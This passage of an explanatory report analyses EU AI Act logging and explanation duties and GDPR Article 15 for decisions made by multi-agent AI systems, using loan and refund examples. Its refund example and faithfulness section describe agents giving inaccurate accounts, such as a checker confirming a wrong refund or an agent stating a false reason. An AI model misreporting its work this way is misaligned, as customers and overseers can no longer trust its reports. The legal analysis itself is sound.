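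## What the law requires of records and of explanations

In the cases so far, companies have mostly decided what to record about their agents. EU law regulates what some systems must log and how long companies must keep the logs. Separate EU rules give people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, and a company can't satisfy that right just by handing over the log.

### The duty to log

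The logging duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A bank's loan agents would normally be high-risk because they assess credit.

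Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). According to the text in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these logs should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider (usually the developer) monitor the system once it is on the market, and let the deployer (the organisation using it) monitor its operation. A lender that builds its own agents is both provider and deployer.

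Article 12 requires specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), these logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the reasons for a match.

Companies with other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant to the three purposes, so it is debatable whether a lender must store the messages its agents exchange or only record that they exchanged them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. That is a good argument for logging handovers where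 they create risk, but Article 12 doesn't mention handovers.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A lender would not have to keep reasoning text that its model provider never released, because that text is not under the lender's control. Banks keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

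Neither article links the retention period to anyone's right to an explanation. A company outside finance could lawfully delete a log after six months, if that period suited the system's purpose, and then, two months later, receive a request to explain the logged decision.

A trace can also lack records held by outside suppliers. Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The rule exempts publicly available open-source tools, but not general-purpose AI models. A bank that buys a search agent could use this agreement to obtain the agent's records, although the article doesn't specifically require suppliers to share logs.

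### Dates after the 2026 delay

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them six days before they were due to start for Annex III systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

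A system already on the market or in service when the logging rules start to apply will be exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Developers of agents often replace the underlying model or rewrite prompts, and the regulation doesn't specify whether these changes are significant. A lender could therefore face a dispute over whether a new model brings its old system under the rules.

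### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

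The right covers decisions in which a person has the final say. If a loan officer refuses an application after reading the agents' assessment, the bank must explain how the assessment contributed to the refusal. The article doesn't require the bank to say which agent mattered most or to provide the trace.

The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until then. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also exempts them from the whole Act, including Article 86. A court might interpret these provisions differently, but an applicant refused a loan today would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

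### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and covers some of the same decisions. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

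A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, so the explanation she received didn't fit the decision.

An expert appointed by an Austrian court concluded that she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

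The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the agency used and how to contest the result. The complexity of the processing doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it.

According to paragraph 59, a company can't meet this requirement merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the automated decision in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

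The case involved a single credit score, but paragraph 59 seems to apply directly to a multi-agent trace, because a trace is a detailed description of the steps in a decision. A bank that sent a refused applicant 30 pages of messages between agents would probably not have explained the refusal. A summary of every message could fail for the same reason. The bank would do better to state which data the system used, what rule or criteria it applied to them, and what change would have reversed the decision.

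The trace can still help the lender prepare that explanation, but it doesn't show what would have happened with different data. As in the earlier example of income and postcode, the lender would have to re-run applications to find out which data made the difference.

An upstream agent's output can also count as a decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. If a bank buys assessments from another company's agent and almost always follows them, that company may therefore owe the applicant an explanation.

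### Whether the explanation must be faithful

The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. If the lender's system decides by postcode but its agent writes that income was too low, repeating the agent's reason would not explain the procedure actually applied, however convincing it sounded. The Court also said that if the Austrian court confirmed a difference between the score Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer and the assessment that led to her being refused, the company would have to explain it.

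The judgment doesn't set a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the decision. The Austrian court had asked whether the customer must receive enough information to check that the decision was based on the explanation she was given. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not directly grant her a right to that information. It said that she could check the accuracy of her personal data under a separate part of Article 15, but accurate data don't show how the agency used them. A lender could have an applicant's correct income and postcode and still name the wrong one as the reason for its decision.

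A regulator or court may be able to check more than the customer can. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A judge could therefore examine a bank's prompts and full traces while the customer receives a short explanation.

Unlike a credit agency with a fixed formula, a lender whose agents run on a language model may not know what procedure it applied. The judgment doesn't specify how much testing the lender must do to find out. The lender could start by stating which data each agent received, but an agent may receive a postcode without using it. Repeating an agent's own explanation without testing it seems legally risky, because experiments have often found such explanations incomplete.

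Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but doesn't explicitly require them to be accurate. An explanation that misstated the AI system's role would presumably still fail, because the article requires the deployer to explain that role. The article doesn't specify how the deployer should determine what the role was.

The 2026 regulation from the European Parliament and Council is more explicit about explanations given to regulators. It lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to explain their systems and, separately, to keep data and documents. Companies can be fined for supplying incorrect or misleading information, and can face daily penalties until they give correct or complete explanations during a formal inspection. These powers mainly cover systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. They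 give companies a strong reason not to mislead the AI Office, but they provide no method for detecting a false reason that an agent gives and the company believes.

### Logging standards in preparation

Two draft standards are meant to help companies comply with Article 12. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025). The European one is prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), which refers to the international draft. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundations and the European one connects them to the AI Act. Neither was final in June 2026. If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

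The ISO/IEC draft requires logging functions to link events and log entries where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The events may come from handoffs of decisions between AI systems or messages between a system and its components. The mortgage lender whose four agents kept unconnected logs would probably not meet this requirement.

Companies would choose which events to log according to risk, and would have to justify their criteria in the technical documentation. The draft therefore requires companies to explain their logging, but not any decision. Logs must also represent events accurately, but a log that accurately records a false reason given by an agent would meet that requirement.

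VDE's summary of the draft says logs must record details of errors and how the system handled them, along with context such as times and component identifiers. In the refund example, every call succeeded, so there was no software error to record. The shop would have logged the date of the retrieved policy only if it had already identified outdated policies as a risk.

The European draft's headings cover which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and what to document, but none covers the reasons for an individual decision. An earlier version covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025). The current Part 1 covers only logging, and human oversight has a separate draft, listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

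### The refund example under these rules

Suppose the shop's customer lives in the EU. Refunds for headphones are not among the uses in Annex III, and the agents are not a safety component of a product. The shop therefore has no duty under the AI Act to log the run or keep the log for six months, and the customer has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The table compares this case with a bank whose agents refuse a personal loan.

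| Rule | Loan agents | Refund agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26: logs | Yes, from 2 December 2027, with an exemption for unchanged older systems | No |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Yes, mainly where a person makes the final decision; little practical effect before December 2027 | No |
| GDPR, Article 15: logic of an automated decision | Yes, if the decision is solely automated | Possibly, if no employee is involved and the effect is significant enough |
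| GDPR, Article 15: access to personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Logging standards | Useful for complying with Article 12 | Voluntary |

Article 86 matters less for fully automated loan decisions because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR largely does.

The GDPR is the only one of these laws that might require the shop to explain a refund. All four agents act without an employee, so the decision is solely automated. It is less clear whether the effect is serious enough. A refusal to pay could count as a legal effect because it concerns what the shop owes under a contract, but the amount is small. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which involved a €10 contract, doesn't settle this, because nobody had asked the Court whether refusing that contract was significant enough.

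A customer who receives $60 too much is unlikely to complain, so this example reverses the two policies. Last year's policy gave a full refund for 14 days and half the price until day 30, and the current one gives a full refund for 30 days. The retriever again passes on last year's rule, so a customer who wrote on day 20 receives $60 instead of $120. The checker again writes that the amount agrees with current policy.

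If the GDPR right applies, the shop can't just send the four log entries or repeat the checker's sentence. It could write: "We used the price and the number of days since your purchase. Our system applied a rule that gives a full refund for 14 days and half the price until day 30. If you had written six days earlier, you would have received $120." The customer could compare this with the current policy on the shop's website and see the mistake. They could also contest the decision and ask for an employee to review it.

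This explanation doesn't mention the retriever or the checker, and the judgment doesn't appear to require it to. Details about those agents help the shop work out which one to repair, but the customer needs to know which rule the shop applied.

If the GDPR right to an explanation doesn't apply, the customer can still ask for their personal data. That would include their message and purchase details, and probably the refund amount calculated for them. It probably wouldn't include the retrieved policy, because the policy isn't about the customer, so they might receive much of the trace without the part that explains the mistake.
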